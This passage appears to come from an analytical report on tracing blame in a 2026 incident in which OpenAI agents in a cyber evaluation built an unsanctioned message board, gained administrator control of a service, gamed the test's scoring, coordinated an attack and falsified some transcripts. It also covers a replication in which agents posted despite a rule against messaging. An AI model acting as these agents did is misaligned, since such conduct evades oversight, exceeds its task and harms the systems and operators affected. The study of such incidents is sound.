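On 13 July, one of the agents posted under another's name by mistake, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Only 429 of more than 63,000 ordinary messages carried a signature, and at least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

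METR describes several limits to these findings:

- Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some messages went through other channels.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.
- METR estimates that agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and although the cases it found were small tests, it cannot rule out others that it missed.
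- The investigators could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The last limit was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out one of the better tests of cause. Without the model, the investigators could not rerun an agent's step with one message removed to see whether the agent would still have joined the attack.

The most serious limit is that people did not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

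GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Arslan's auditor, by contrast, repeated accusations already in the record. METR noticed no deliberate lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

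The totals are more reliable than the findings about particular agents. If the model misread a few dozen transcripts, the total of about 700 would still be roughly right, but a company might be wrong about the one agent it wanted to understand.

Most of the 700 participants were also not but-for causes, because hundreds of others would have continued the attack without them. However, the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. Their actions were therefore not individually reasonable, so this was not diffuse causation.

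### Which human decisions mattered

OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

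On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, switched to a fresh copy and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were using a new board. OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders had not known about the earlier board or understood why communication between agents mattered.

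Stopping the June run would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from runs that began on 7 July. But the internal model was in training while the earlier board existed, so a quicker response might have changed what the model learned. It might also have led someone to ask why isolated agents could write to a shared service at all.

The decision to resume on 7 July is more clearly a but-for cause. Whoever approved it may not have known about the board, but Thompson would ask whether they should have known, since colleagues had identified it ten days earlier.

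Other people contributed too. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. Each choice had a reason, and different people probably made them.

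This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and there is much less public information about why the June run continued than about why an agent joined the attack. The terms METR agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of the human decisions therefore comes only from OpenAI, which refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without explaining who had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is reviewing its procedures separately.

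### Whether some agents acted as coordinators

Nobody put an agent in charge, but some began organising others. The agent that opened the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor assigned hundreds of agents to find ways to cheat the test's scoring system. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

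This made blame easier to place in one respect, because an assignment on the board is evidence of who asked whom to do what, much like an entry in an orchestrator's decision log. The agents also named owners for shared resources and let others veto risky steps.

These records were less useful than an orchestrator's would be, because the coordinators had no real authority. One agent announced a high-stakes step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, but that shows little about whether they agreed.

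The agent most visible in the wider project was also not a leading coordinator of the attack. Other agents, including one called JAN183411, assigned most of that work. An investigator who blamed whichever agent had assigned the most work could easily have picked the wrong one.

Many agents seem to have joined because they read about another agent's success, not because a coordinator recruited them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. The investigators are still unsure who assigned the search to the agent that found the first working credentials, although they have a likely candidate.

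The eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol rated as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. The drop does not show that the attack depended on them, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. METR also suspects that its analysis exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were.

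Identifying a coordinator would not have changed who had to answer for the attack, since every agent belonged to OpenAI.

These two cases can't show whether failures are harder to trace when no agent is in charge, because neither has an orchestrated counterpart with the same agents and the same task. An orchestrator in AI Village might have asked to see the mailing list before sending anyone to look for it, or might have written "find the 93-person list" into its plan and kept all four agents searching for longer. A thousand workers under an orchestrator would also have produced transcripts too long for people to read.

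The two cases may make tracing errors look easier than it usually is. AI Village publishes its records, and OpenAI kept its agents' written reasoning and let outsiders read it, but few companies do either.

### One configuration line

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, looked for the cause of the coordination in the agents' environment. Their method rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. If H is that cause and h is the reported event, the effect is

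τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

For the Hugging Face incident, they ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than those in the attack. The agents worked in separate containers, and half could not finish their task because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent. One line in the configuration listed a shared message board. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first within about a minute, and all 35 read other agents' posts.

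In the control, the same line listed a read-only service instead. The board was still running, but no agent posted on it. The effect on agents without a key was 11/35 − 0, or about 31 percentage points. Wang and colleagues calculate that such a difference would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Their calculation assumes the agents were independent, although they were reading each other's posts.

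In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so its higher rate does not show that the rule increased posting.

The experiment reproduces only the first step of the incident. No agent passed on a key, because none of the agents holding keys opened the board. The researchers also provided the board, while OpenAI's agents had to make one out of a service meant for something else. The experiment therefore shows only that one line was enough for agents to start coordinating on a board that already existed.

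Chance may have determined which agent posted first, but a person decides which services the agents can reach. An investigator can identify that design choice without knowing which agent used the access, and the person responsible can change it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise keeping shared services out of such sandboxes instead of relying on a rule.

OpenAI's own repairs worked in a similar way. It blocked its research sandboxes' access to the package service on 20 July and later removed the service from them. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the internal model. METR's investigators first arrived on 29 July, so OpenAI had made its most important repairs before anyone outside the company began tracing what each agent had done. Switching off every agent would be harder for a hospital that depended on them to order medicines.
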